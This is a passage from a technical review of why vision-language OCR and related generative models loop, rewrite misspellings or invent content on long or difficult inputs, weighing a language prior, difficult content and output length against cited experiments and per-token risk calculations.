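### Pages that make no sense

Another way to measure the prior is to remove the help that language normally gives. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* with DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page into very few visual tokens. They altered the text of 112 English pages and rendered it as new images. In the sentence test, they replaced important words with absurd ones, so that "published" became "breadboxed" and "Speaker" became "Squeaker". In the word tests, they swapped two letters or shuffled all the letters in a tenth of the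 words. Finally, they made pages containing only random strings of letters.

The table shows the average precision in three modes. Tiny compresses the page the most and Base the least.

| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
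| Random letters only | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

When DeepSeek-OCR made errors, it often replaced the printed text with a more ordinary word. It wrote "already" for "ayreadl", "Square" for "Squeaker" and "expected" for "eepetadr", a shuffled form of "repeated". Absurd words lowered precision by 11 points in Tiny mode but by less than one in Base mode. The model apparently uses language to fill in detail that the compressed image lacks, and does so much less when it has more visual tokens. In Tiny mode, precision also fell on pages with more text.

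Liang and colleagues then tested two DeepSeek-OCR modes and 11 other models on both normal and random pages. The table shows six of these 13 configurations.

| System | Normal text | Random letters | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 4.9 |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4% | 80.0% | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7% | 56.8% | 41.9 |
| Nougat | 96.8% | 37.9% | 58.9 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% | 59.8 |
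| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% | 68.2 |

PaddleOCR-v5 is a traditional pipeline that separates visual recognition from language. Its small loss shows that the random letters were legible. Liang and colleagues conclude that pipelines are more robust, but their evidence comes from one system. The only other pipeline, MinerU, scored 8.9% even on normal text because it treated the whole page as a single box. MonkeyOCR's result also shows that losses vary widely among the models the researchers class as end-to-end.

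They also conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in compressed modes comes from language rather than the image. The random-text test doesn't establish this, because random text is harder in other ways too. A common word is often a single token, whereas a string like "qUtjpy" may take four or five. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it will get 90% of one-token words right but only 59% of five-token strings, even if it uses the image equally well for both. Random strings are also unlike almost anything in the training data, so the model has had little practice at reading them.

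*Reading or Guessing?* found that scrambling characters in Ancient Greek text raised the median character error rate by 13 to 42 points for the five vision-language models, but by only 3 to 6 points for two traditional systems. The paper acknowledges that this result is open to the same difficulty, since the models may have been repairing the text or may simply cope badly with unfamiliar sequences. Changing the order of intact words added at most 0.6 points, so expectations about whole sentences seem to matter much less than expectations about letters.

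Meaningless words also cause far fewer errors when the rest of the page is normal. Lee and colleagues replaced about 4% of the words on English pages with random letters. olmOCR 2 got 1.4% of those words wrong, and DeepSeek-OCR 2, a successor to the model that Liang and colleagues tested, got 3.8% wrong. In an earlier version of the study, Lee and colleagues altered about one word in eight in a set of research papers, and random letters did not lower the word-level scores of GLM-OCR or PaddleOCR-VL. These models can transcribe improbable strings, so the collapse on fully random pages probably has causes besides the prior.

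### Corrected spelling

Misspelled words are a fairer test because they are legible and the text around them is normal. Lee and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters in a test of 15 systems on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, which produced the example of "prbolem" becoming "problem". The altered words also caused errors in unaltered ones. Qwen3-VL 4B got 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong on pages with altered words, compared with 0.40% on clean pages. The rate rose only from 0.35% to 0.41% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0.40% to 0.57% for Tesseract.

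Lee and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL 4B by highlighting one word on each of 500 pages and asking the model to read it. The model restored the original spelling of 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the words with lookalike letters, but never did so for random strings. It restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, and none with eight or more.

Lost attention doesn't appear to cause the rewriting. Scrambling a word roughly doubled the model's attention to it in one early layer and one late layer, although attention dipped in some middle layers. Lee and colleagues propose that rewriting depends on how far the misspelling changes the model's internal representation. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the final-layer representation was closest to the one for the correct spelling. But the model predicts its first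 output token from that representation. If it is about to write "problem" in both cases, the two representations will be similar, so the similarity may be a result of the rewriting and not its cause.

The experiment still shows that the prior can override clear print at the first token, even when length plays no part. The model had to write only one word, so it had no earlier output that could have diluted its attention or reinforced itself.

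Historical documents show similar effects. Gardella and colleagues found that vision-language models corrected some spelling errors and left others alone, which makes the changes hard to predict. The OCR system Surya often produced English words when letters in Spanish documents were ambiguous. docTR kept the original misspellings but introduced misreadings.

However, a model can also get a word wrong by misreading the image. *Reading or Guessing?* measured how much the image raised the probability of each token in models' Greek transcriptions. When olmOCR 2 replaced a whole word with another, the image contributed less than when the model confused similar letters, as expected if language expectations displace the image. For Qwen3-VL 8B the image contributed more, so its wrong words seem to come from misreading the page rather than neglecting it.

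They also tried M3ID, the correction that grows with the length of the output. On Greek pages, it reduced the median character error rate of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points, but on Arabic it raised the rate by 7.8 and 2.9 points. The Arabic images each contained a single line, so the output had little time to drift. The difference is therefore loosely consistent with fading, but the script and the scoring also differed. Fading alone also doesn't explain why the correction raised the error rate so much on Arabic.

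### Separating the prior from length

There is strong evidence that a language prior can change what a model transcribes, but much weaker evidence that the prior grows stronger during a transcription, since that evidence comes from captions and from calculations about attention. If the prior overrides one word in a thousand at every point on the page, a longer page will contain more wrong words because it has more words, even if the decoder doesn't change along the way.

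A test of fading would have to present the same word at two different points in the output and keep everything else the same, including the page image, the number of visual tokens, the clarity of the print, the word's tokens and the sentence just before it. The test could give the model a page with a correct transcription of everything above a chosen line, then repeat this with only the last sentence of that transcription. Using correct text would rule out accumulated mistakes, and choosing pages without repeated passages would limit self-reinforcement. The shortened version might confuse a model that has always started at the top of the page, so the test would work best on a model that had also learned to start partway down.

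Changing a single character in the image and checking whether the output changes is a better test than removing the image altogether, as Favero and colleagues did. Removing the image can't distinguish a word the model ignored from one it could have predicted anyway. Huangfu and colleagues have already made pairs of images that differ in one character, and used them to trace how information travels from the image to the next token. Swapping the character changed the model's scores in the expected direction in every pair they kept, but all of those pairs came from short outputs. If the model relies less on the image as its output gets longer, the same swap should have less effect after 5,000 tokens than after 50.

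## Third explanation: difficult content, not length

The third explanation places the cause on the page: decoders fail at difficult places, and long documents have more of them.

Suppose one page in twenty has such a place, and the model fails on 10% of those pages and on no others. A random page then has a 0.5% chance of failure. A 100-page volume contains about five difficult pages, and the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The volume is therefore about 80 times as likely to contain a failure as a random page, even though the decoder works the same way throughout.

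Experience with large collections partly supports this explanation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says loops occur particularly on blank, degraded or content-rich pages. But content-rich pages probably also need the longest transcriptions, so length could also explain their loops. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) cites earlier findings that complex layouts and high line counts predict errors on historical pages, and that large, undivided regions of 19th-century newsprint cause loops. These findings don't separate content from length either, which would require experiments that keep the amount of text the same.

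### The same text at different sizes

*Hawkeye* comes close to such an experiment. Participants filmed objects such as food packets and books while walking backwards for about eight seconds. The researchers took up to six frames from each clip, so the words stayed the same while their median height fell from 28 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last. They used a transcription of each clip's sharp opening as the correct text for all its frames, and people checked these transcriptions for the test set of 1,331 frames from 224 videos.

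An output counted as a loop if it reached the token cap, which was 4,096 for the models in the table. The longest correct text in the collection has 2,171 tokens, so an output that reached the cap was almost certainly wrong.

| Model | Loop rate, text up to 20 pixels high | Loop rate, larger text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, unmodified | 14.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, fine-tuned | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, unmodified | 8.5% | 4.1% |
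| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 5.2% | 1.9% |

All four models looped at least twice as often on the smaller text. The amount of text is unlikely to explain this, since most clips include both sizes. It isn't perfectly matched between the two sizes, though, because objects covered in fine print have more words and supply more of the small-text frames.

Fine-tuning halved the 4-billion-parameter model's loop rate on small text, but it did not reduce other unsupported words. Among outputs that did not loop, the share of words absent from the correct text was 26.5% before fine-tuning and 26.6% after. For the larger model, it rose from 21.4% to 24.7%, which is within the margin of error. These figures include misread words as well as invented ones. Small print makes both loops and unsupported words more common, but a model can evidently learn to loop less without producing fewer unsupported words.

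Training may not explain all of the improvement. The fine-tuned models received images enlarged threefold, while the unmodified models did not. Enlarging an image adds no detail, but it can spread each letter over more visual tokens, which may itself prevent some loops.

One of the study's chosen examples shows how a misreading can lead to a loop. The text on the back of a book begins "Every so often a book appears that revolutionizes our understanding". The unmodified 4B model garbled this sentence, then repeated "The story is not the story, but the story of the story". The tiny print probably caused the first mistake, but the language prior and self-reinforcement could have contributed to what followed.

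However, illegible text does not always lead to a loop. Every model was prompted to write nothing if it could not read any text, and GPT-5 returned an empty output on 14.5% of the small-text frames and never looped. The unmodified 4B model looped on 17.1% of images from ten general OCR collections, more often than on the small text in the videos, so tiny print is not the only trigger.

### Repeated words in synthetic speech

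Legible text can also be difficult to follow if it repeats itself. The best controlled evidence for this comes from text-to-speech models, which read text aloud. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) gave six such models sentences like "The dog was very big", with "very" repeated up to 32 times. Each sentence had a control with the same number of words, in which different words replaced the copies. A speech recogniser transcribed the audio so the researchers could count the words.

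At six or more repetitions, the models produced exactly the right number of words in 18.2% of the repetitive sentences and 94.3% of the controls. Below six, the two kinds of sentence gave similar results. Accuracy on the repetitive sentences fell from 40.5% at six repetitions to 6.8% at 32 but stayed high on the controls, so sentence length can't explain the gap.

Repeated words lowered accuracy even when the copies were not next to each other. In another test, Borodin and colleagues kept the sentence length fixed and changed the number of different words in the repeating pattern. Accuracy was 10.4% with one word, 47.9% with two, 73.6% with four and 93.1% with eight. Tables and registers often contain such patterns, since each row may repeat several entries in the same order.

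With eight or more repetitions, 51.3% of the outputs stopped early or had too few copies, while 36.3% looped or had too many. Self-reinforcement should produce too many copies, not too few, so losing count seems to be a separate problem from getting stuck.

Results from two other models, which don't generate output from left to right, suggest what might help. F5-TTS also had difficulty with repetition, getting 25.6% of repetitive sentences correct compared with 85.6% of controls. VITS did not, getting 65.6% of repetitive sentences and 58.9% of controls correct. VITS predicts a duration for each input token, which gives every repetition its own place in the audio, whereas F5-TTS uses a single total duration. Giving F5-TTS the correct total did not help with 12 or more repetitions. The correct total length is apparently not enough for a model to keep track of its position in the output, and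 OCR decoders usually have no component like the duration predictor in VITS.

There is a good argument that this result applies to images. If a page has twenty identical rows, the row the decoder has just written matches all of them, so the decoder can't find the next row from the words alone and would have to use each row's position in the image. Speech models still lost count, even though the words in their input also have positions.

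But a speech model has to keep its place for longer, because a spoken word usually takes many output tokens and a printed word only a few. A page also has margins, neighbouring columns and other landmarks that a sentence lacks, and few pages contain the same word six times in a row. The study supports the idea that repetitive content can make a model lose its place, but it can't show how often this happens in OCR. It also doesn't apply to blank pages, which have nothing to count.

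It also does not rule out an effect of length in longer outputs. When four of the models had to say 128 words in place of the repeated one, even the controls reached a median of only 66.5. The standard controls cycle through eight words, so mild repetition may have contributed to the shortfall.

### Videos with little to describe

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *VIDEOSTF* that models describing videos repeat themselves less often when the video is blank, the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of content caused loops. They tested ten models, which receive each video as a small number of still frames. For five of the models, they also replaced the video with black frames, random noise or 16 copies of a single frame. The table gives the percentage of descriptions in which any sequence of five tokens appeared more than once.

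| Model | Black | Noise | One frame, 16 copies | 1 genuine frame | 8 genuine frames | 16 genuine frames | 32 genuine frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| LLaVA-Video, video-only training | 11 | 0 | 30 | 4 | 64 | 68 | 61 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 0 | 0 | 12 | 26 | 87 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0 | 2 | 27 | 15 | 59 | 63 | 74 |

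Black frames and noise caused very little repetition, and 16 copies of one frame caused less repetition than 16 different frames did. In the three models that repeated themselves most, the repetition rate rose steeply up to about eight frames and then largely levelled off. Most repeated phrases identified the same person, object or scene again, for example "woman in the green shirt".

This is evidence against the claim that empty input causes repetition. It fits better with the idea that models repeat themselves when slightly different inputs require nearly the same words. A catalogue with hundreds of similar entries may be the closest equivalent in OCR.

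Still, a model can correctly describe a black video in one short sentence, which leaves little room for a repeated phrase, whereas any sentence transcribed from a blank page is an error. The measure also counts repetition much milder than a loop. At 32 frames, 82% of ShareGPT4Video's descriptions were repetitive, but only 17% of all its descriptions reached the 1,024-token cap. Those severe cases resemble OCR loops, and they kept growing when Cao and colleagues raised the cap to 4,096.

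Blurring two of 32 frames raised LLaVA-Video's repetition rate only from 8% to 10%, while replacing them with frames from another video raised it to 17%. However, the model still had 30 clear frames of the same scene, whereas a model transcribing a damaged line of print usually has no other copy of that line.

The study also weakens the case for fading attention as the cause of loops. In the LLaVA-Video model trained only on video, the share of attention on the frames fell from about 19% in the first 50 output tokens to just under 10% in the last 50. The decline was almost identical in repetitive and normal descriptions.

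### Triggers in documents

In OCR, the best-documented triggers are blank pages, rows of dots, tables with empty cells and unfamiliar scripts. These could cause a decoder to lose track of its position on the page in different ways.

A blank page has no text for the decoder to follow. If the decoder writes a sentence instead of stopping, as OvisOCR2 did on the 1881 leaf, nothing in the image corresponds to that sentence, so the image provides no information about what comes next or when the text is complete.

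Rows of dots, known as dot leaders, often connect an entry to a price or page number. They contain enough to read, but almost nothing distinguishes one point in the row from another. After 20 dots, the recent output and the next part of the image both look much as they did after 19. The decoder has to track its exact position in the row, while every dot it writes may make another dot more probable.

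In *Lot Machine*, Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026) used Gemini models to extract entries from historical German auction catalogues. When the pages contained dot leaders, the models kept writing dots until the requests timed out. Adding an instruction to ignore dotted lines stabilised the models. The dots were still in the images, which suggests that the loops depended on the models writing the dots and not only on the dots being there. Gardella and colleagues saw similar loops with the Uruguayan documents.

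Empty table cells combine both difficulties because they contain no text to find, yet the model must write something for each one, often the same pair of formatting tags. A row of ten empty cells can therefore require ten identical outputs. If the table has no ruled lines, the image may not clearly show how many cells there are. *TDATR* (2026) reports that its table-recognition model had trouble locating such cells because they lack visual cues. *Enhancing Table Recognition with Vision LLMs* (2024) found that vision-language models did notably worse on tables with many empty cells and tended to skip them. Both results show models losing track of their position in the table, but neither paper reports loops from this cause.

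Other papers report loops in tables but do not isolate the effect of empty cells. In *Semantic Triplet Restoration* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR frequently failed on images of Chinese tables. In one example it repeated a short fragment until it reached the output limit, and in another it invented field names and values. The paper attributes these failures to a lack of training on long Chinese tables. In *PubTables-v2* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL repeated the last name on the second page of a document until it reached the token limit. There was no next name to transcribe, so the model had to end the list. Two sizes of the model also looped on the same four-page document, but with very different patterns. The document probably helped to cause both loops, but it did not determine what the models repeated.

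An unfamiliar script can cause errors even if the print is sharp and the page is full. The decoder may not recognise the next character well enough to choose the right token. Once it has written a wrong one, its output no longer matches the line it was reading, which makes it harder to find what comes next.

In their test of clean and altered pages, Lee and colleagues recorded complete failures separately from ordinary errors. The complete failures included loops, refusals, empty outputs and text in the wrong script.

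| Model | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| olmOCR 2 | 0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.1% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 2.4% | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 7.0% |

Repetition was the main type of failure for Gemma 4 E2B, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and olmOCR 2. Altering the characters made little difference. Gemma 4 E2B failed on 12.3% of the original pages across the three languages, and on 11.9% of the pages with random character substitutions.

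Text length is a poor explanation for these differences. The English pages averaged 3,531 characters, the Korean pages 2,214 and the Chinese pages 1,626, so the longest pages had the fewest failures. Character counts don't translate directly into tokens, but Gemma 4 E2B's jump from 0.1% to 29.6% is hard to attribute to output length alone.

### Why the model does not recover

A trigger can explain where a loop starts, but not why it continues. Most triggers cover only part of a page. A row of dots, for example, ends at a price, and the next entry may be clearly printed. If the decoder wrote five extra dots and then transcribed the price, the error would be minor. It becomes a loop only if the decoder never resumes transcribing the page.

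The same pages can also produce very different loop counts after a change in training, which difficult content can't explain. In *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), the average loop count on one benchmark rose from 3.0 to 10.3 after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example transcriptions. It then fell to 2.3 after reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs.

A loop therefore requires both an initial error and a failure to recover. Suppose a page has ten rows of dots, and the decoder has a 1% chance of losing its place in each row. About 4.9% of such pages will end in a loop if the decoder recovers half the time, compared with about 0.5% if it recovers 95% of the time. Content mainly affects the chance of an initial error, while self-reinforcement can make recovery less likely.

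Length could still matter under this explanation, even if every loop starts at a trigger. If recovery becomes harder as the output grows, a row of dots will be more likely to cause a loop near the end of a long transcription than near the beginning.

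## Does the risk per token rise as the output grows?

The three explanations lead to different predictions about the *risk per token*, the chance that a transcription that has been correct so far fails at the next token. If the image loses influence as the output grows, the risk should rise too. If difficult content causes the failures, the risk depends on what comes next on the page, not on how much the model has already written. The prediction from self-reinforcement is less clear, because a longer output contains more phrases that the model could repeat, but a phrase gains probability only once the model has started repeating it.

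### The baseline of constant risk

Long outputs fail more often than short ones even if the risk never changes. If r is the risk per token, the chance that a transcription of T tokens contains a failure is

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that copy long data into computer code.

For example, Nougat fell into loops on 1.5% of pages, with about 1,400 tokens per page. If the risk were the same at every token, that risk, r, would be about 1.1 in 100,000.

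| Output length in tokens | Chance of failure at constant risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 70,000 | 53% |
| 140,000 | 78% |

Nougat could not have written the longer outputs, because its output was capped at 4,096 tokens. The table only shows what would happen if the risk per token were constant. A hundred separate pages of average length would also have a 78% chance of containing at least one loop.

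The risk per token rises with length only if failures exceed this curve. One way to check is to compare outputs with others twice as long. If 90% of outputs with 10,000 tokens succeed and the risk per token is constant, 81% of outputs with 20,000 tokens should succeed. A lower figure would mean that the average risk per token had risen.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes a well-known version of this argument, in which an error rate of 1% per token leaves only a 37% chance of a correct 100-token output. Models write coherent texts of several pages, which would be almost impossible at that rate. The paper proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. If k of the n tokens are key tokens with error rate a, and the others have a much lower rate b, then

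P(success) = (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a transcription, the key tokens might be those at the end of a row of dots or after the last entry in a table. If their number grows in proportion to the text, the curve looks the same as before. But if longer pages have more of them per line, the average risk per token rises even though the model is no more likely to fail at any one of them.

A mixture of easy and difficult pages can have the opposite effect. Suppose a tenth of the pages are difficult, with a failure risk of 1 in 1,000 per token, and the rest have no risk. The average risk at the first token is 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 tokens, 63% of the difficult pages have failed, and the average risk among the surviving pages has dropped to about 4 in 100,000, although no page has become safer. Failure counts from an ordinary collection can therefore hide an increase in risk or suggest one that isn't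 there.

### Mistakes that stay in the context

Exposure bias could also make the risk rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of this for language models that work in steps:

qₜ ≈ q + c × (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ₋₁)

Here qₜ is the chance of an error at step t, q is the chance when all earlier steps are correct, and c is the amount each earlier error adds to the chance of a new one. The error rate then grows exponentially, as q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. If c is 1 in 10,000, for example, the rate is 15% higher after 1,400 tokens, which would be easy to miss over a single page, and 2.7 times as high after 10,000. The paper does not fit the model to data, and it notes that the error rate need not rise if some steps are easier than others.

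*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the effect by inserting errors into the history of language models carrying out long tasks. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Longer contexts also lowered accuracy. Larger models were less sensitive to length but just as vulnerable to their own errors. These results support exposure bias only as an explanation for errors that follow a first mistake.

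### Longer pages in DeepSeek-OCR

Liang and colleagues measured how well DeepSeek-OCR transcribed normal pages of different lengths before altering text to test the language prior. The table shows its precision on clean renderings of the text in three modes.

| Text length in tokens | Tiny, 64 visual tokens | Small, 100 visual tokens | Base, 256 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
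| 900–1,000 | 87.7% | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 74.0% | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| 1,500–1,600 | 53.6% | 84.4% | 95.8% |
| 1,700–1,800 | 60.0% | 74.3% | 94.3% |
| 2,400–2,500 | 13.7% | 13.6% | 84.0% |

A constant risk per token can't produce such a steep decline. If the risk were constant and a failure ruined the rest of the page, doubling the text would roughly double the loss. In Tiny mode, the loss would then have grown from 1.4 points on the shortest pages to just under 3 points on pages of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens, but it grew to 26.

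However, each mode has a fixed number of visual tokens, so a page with more text also has fewer of them per word. In Tiny mode, each visual token represents about 10 text tokens on the shortest pages and about 20 on pages twice as long. The letters also get smaller when the model shrinks the page to a fixed size.

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025), the paper that introduced the model, suggests that precision falls on long documents because their layouts are more complex and their text becomes blurred. The clean renderings, which removed the original layouts, raised Tiny mode's precision on pages of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens from 58.7% to 74.0%. Layout therefore explains part of the decline, but much of it remains.

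The longer groups also contain very few pages. Wei and colleagues counted 100 pages with up to 1,300 tokens in the same collection, and only four of those had more than 1,200. Liang and colleagues used 112 pages, which leaves 12 for all the groups above 1,300 tokens. One or two unusual pages could explain why Tiny mode did better at 1,700 tokens than at 1,500.

Comparing Tiny and Small modes roughly separates the effect of length from that of density. In both modes, a visual token covers a square of 64 by 64 pixels in the resized image. Pages with the same amount of text per visual token therefore have letters of about the same size, but the pages in Small mode contain 50% to 60% more text.

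| Text tokens per visual token | Tiny: text length | Tiny: precision | Small: text length | Small: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 600–700 | 98.6% | 1,000–1,100 | 95.2% |
| about 12 | 700–800 | 96.7% | 1,100–1,200 | 94.2% |
| about 13 | 800–900 | 94.5% | 1,300–1,400 | 87.6% |
| about 15 | 900–1,000 | 87.7% | 1,400–1,500 | 90.9% |
| about 16 | 1,000–1,100 | 86.2% | 1,600–1,700 | 87.0% |
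| about 18 | 1,100–1,200 | 80.7% | 1,700–1,800 | 74.3% |

Precision falls by 18 points in Tiny mode and 21 in Small from the first row to the last. Within a row, the longer pages have lower precision in four cases and higher precision in two, and the gap never exceeds 7 points. Density seems to explain most of the decline. Length may add a little, but there are too few long pages to be sure.

Five other models, including Qwen2.5-VL 72B and dots.ocr, did better than DeepSeek-OCR on the longest pages, with a precision between 98.6% and 100% at 2,400 to 2,500 tokens. Their decoders had to write just as much text, so this length is not too long for models of this kind. PaddleOCR-v5, the traditional pipeline, dropped to 70.4%. It doesn't write the page as one growing output, so its precision probably dropped because the text was harder to read.

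### The stress test

Liang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-OCR on much longer texts. They had GPT-5.1 write five stories of 5,000 words each and repeated each story until it reached about 20,000 tokens. They then made 40 versions of each, from 500 to 20,000 tokens in steps of 500, and rendered them as images. Tiny mode worked up to about 6,000 tokens, but its precision fell to zero by 8,500. Precision also reached zero by 8,500 tokens in Base mode and Large mode (400 visual tokens), and by 10,500 in Small mode.

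The length of the output can't have caused these errors, because they began with the first words. In Base mode, the model transcribed the opening of one story almost perfectly when the image contained 2,500 tokens. With 3,000 tokens, it replaced the first sentence, about a phonograph in a bookshop, with one about the growth of the Internet. With 3,500, it looped on "The first time in the past". The print became smaller and denser as the number of tokens in the image increased.

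The final collapse is harder to explain. Tiny and Large modes reached zero at the same length. Liang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a limit on how much information the encoder can capture, but if the number of visual tokens set that limit, Large mode should have handled about six times as much text as Tiny mode.

Two other factors may have contributed. A story of 5,000 words has roughly 6,500 tokens, so the longer versions repeat its opening, and repeated text can make a model lose its place. Wei and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-OCR with a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, so its training data probably included no full transcriptions longer than that. Neither factor explains why Small mode lasted longer than the other modes.

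### More text at the same letter size

Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, tried to separate the effect of the amount of text from that of letter size. They shuffled blocks of text from novels, laws and other sources to make the content harder to predict, then had DeepSeek-OCR transcribe images containing more and more text. It transcribed short texts almost perfectly. Its results on somewhat longer texts were unpredictable, and it failed on nearly all texts beyond a further limit.

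In the statistical model fitted to these results, the chance of collapse rises from about 9% to 88% when the text becomes 2.2 times as long and the number of visual tokens stays fixed. If the risk per token were constant, the chance would rise only to 19%.

Zhuang and colleagues shifted the images that had failed in the unpredictable range by up to 16 pixels and kept the best transcription of each. Nearly all of these transcriptions had less than 5% error, although the amount of text was the same, so output length was not the main problem in this range. The researchers attribute the original failures to letters that fell across the boundaries between image patches. Beyond the upper limit, shifting the images did not help.

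They then pasted 150 texts with fewer than 5,000 characters and 150 with more than 15,000 onto blank canvases of the same size, with letters equally large in both groups. The model still failed on the long texts and did better on the short ones. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the long texts exceeded the capacity of the visual tokens.

However, the long texts also required outputs at least three times as long, and the printed areas of the canvas were about equally dense in both groups. Capacity could explain the difference only if the encoder used the visual tokens for blank areas to store text from elsewhere in the image. That is possible, because part of DeepSeek-OCR's encoder combines information from the whole image, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The result is therefore also some of the best evidence that output length itself could do harm.

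Zhuang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL, which normally uses more visual tokens for larger images. Under those conditions, its error rate did not rise significantly as the texts got longer. When they reduced every image to about 324 visual tokens, the model went through the same stages as DeepSeek-OCR and collapsed. The outputs were meant to be equally long in both tests, so the shortage of visual tokens explains the collapse much better than output length does.

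### Copying without an image

When a model copies text instead of transcribing an image, legibility is not a factor. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to copy strings made up of two symbols. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. In another test, they made every string 1,000 symbols long by repeating a short pattern, then randomly changed some of the symbols to vary the amount of repetition. The models copied the more repetitive strings correctly less often.

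Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that frontier models copied random letters almost perfectly, but often stopped too early or wrote too much when the strings contained long runs of one letter. They also proved that in one restricted class of models, once a run of identical tokens is long enough, making it longer doesn't change the next prediction at all. Such a model can't copy a run that long and stop in the right place.

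Both groups think that models find their place by matching the last few symbols they wrote with the same symbols in the source. If so, longer text could cause more errors even without any loss of attention, because the number of pairs of sequences that match by chance grows with the square of the length. A random string of 1,000 letters has about one matching pair of four-letter sequences, while a random string of 1,000 zeros and ones has about one matching pair of 19-digit sequences, so a model has to compare many more symbols to be sure of its place in the binary string. Similarly, a catalogue with 1,000 similar entries has about 100 times as many pairs that a model could confuse as a catalogue with 100.

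If an OCR model relies more on matching text than on positions in the image, the risk per token will rise much more in long, repetitive documents than in ordinary prose.

### Image descriptions that run out of things to describe

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) investigated whether length itself is why invented objects tend to appear late in image descriptions. They had three large vision-language models (LVLMs) describe 500 photographs and recorded where each invented object appeared, as a fraction of the answer's length.

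The invented objects appeared earlier when the photographs were cropped to about a third of their area. They also appeared earlier when the prompt included two sentences describing the photograph and asked for further details. Adding more sentences to the prompt made them appear earlier still.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models invent objects when they run out of things to describe. Models tend to avoid repetition but also to produce complete answers, so they add plausible objects, often the same ones from one prompt to the next. When the researchers used five different prompts for each photograph, about 70% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared in at least two of the five answers.

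The cropping test is the better evidence because it adds no text. The extra sentences in the other test also made the context longer, so an error that depended on total length would have appeared earlier in the answer too.

Zheng and colleagues used their explanation to develop a method for reducing invented objects. They first induce the problem by replacing the end-of-sequence token of a finished description with "There is also", which pushes the model to name another object. They also ask it to imagine what might be outside the frame. They then search the description for objects that the model also imagined there, or whose pattern of attention on the image resembles that of the induced object. Finally, they suppress these suspects by adding them to the context and penalising the tokens that become more likely as a result:

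corrected score = 2 × normal score − score with the suspects in the context

Comparing attention patterns identified invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a score of 82.3, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. An object's position in the answer scored 70.7, so the length of the output so far helps predict invented objects, but less well than attention patterns do. The share of attention on the image scored 44.9, which counts against the idea that models invent things simply because less of their attention is on the image. Suppression reduced the proportion of descriptions with an invented object from 52.2% to 41.6% and hardly changed their average length.

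Longer descriptions are also more likely to contain an invented object even if the risk per object is constant. If each object has a 5% chance of being invented, 23% of descriptions with five objects will contain at least one invented object, compared with 54% of those with 15. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) report both the share of objects that were invented and the share of descriptions that contained any, which helps check whether the risk per object rises. They found that hallucination generally increased with length.

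Han and colleagues asked models short questions about their own image descriptions, such as whether there was a potted plant in the picture, and trained them to prefer descriptions that agreed with their answers. After training, LLaVA-NeXT had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original model had at 40%. It also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects present, 59.7% instead of 63.1%.

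These findings apply only partly to transcription, because a page supplies new text until its last line, where the output should stop. If Zheng and colleagues are right, the risk should be greatest where the text runs out, not after a certain number of tokens. The 1881 leaf is an extreme case because it has no text at all. On a half-empty page, a model should be more likely to invent text just after the last line than at the same point on a full page.

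### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies had a model transcribe the same passage early and late in its output with everything else unchanged. Moving the passage down the page also changes its position in the image, and feeding the model more pages adds visual tokens as well as output.

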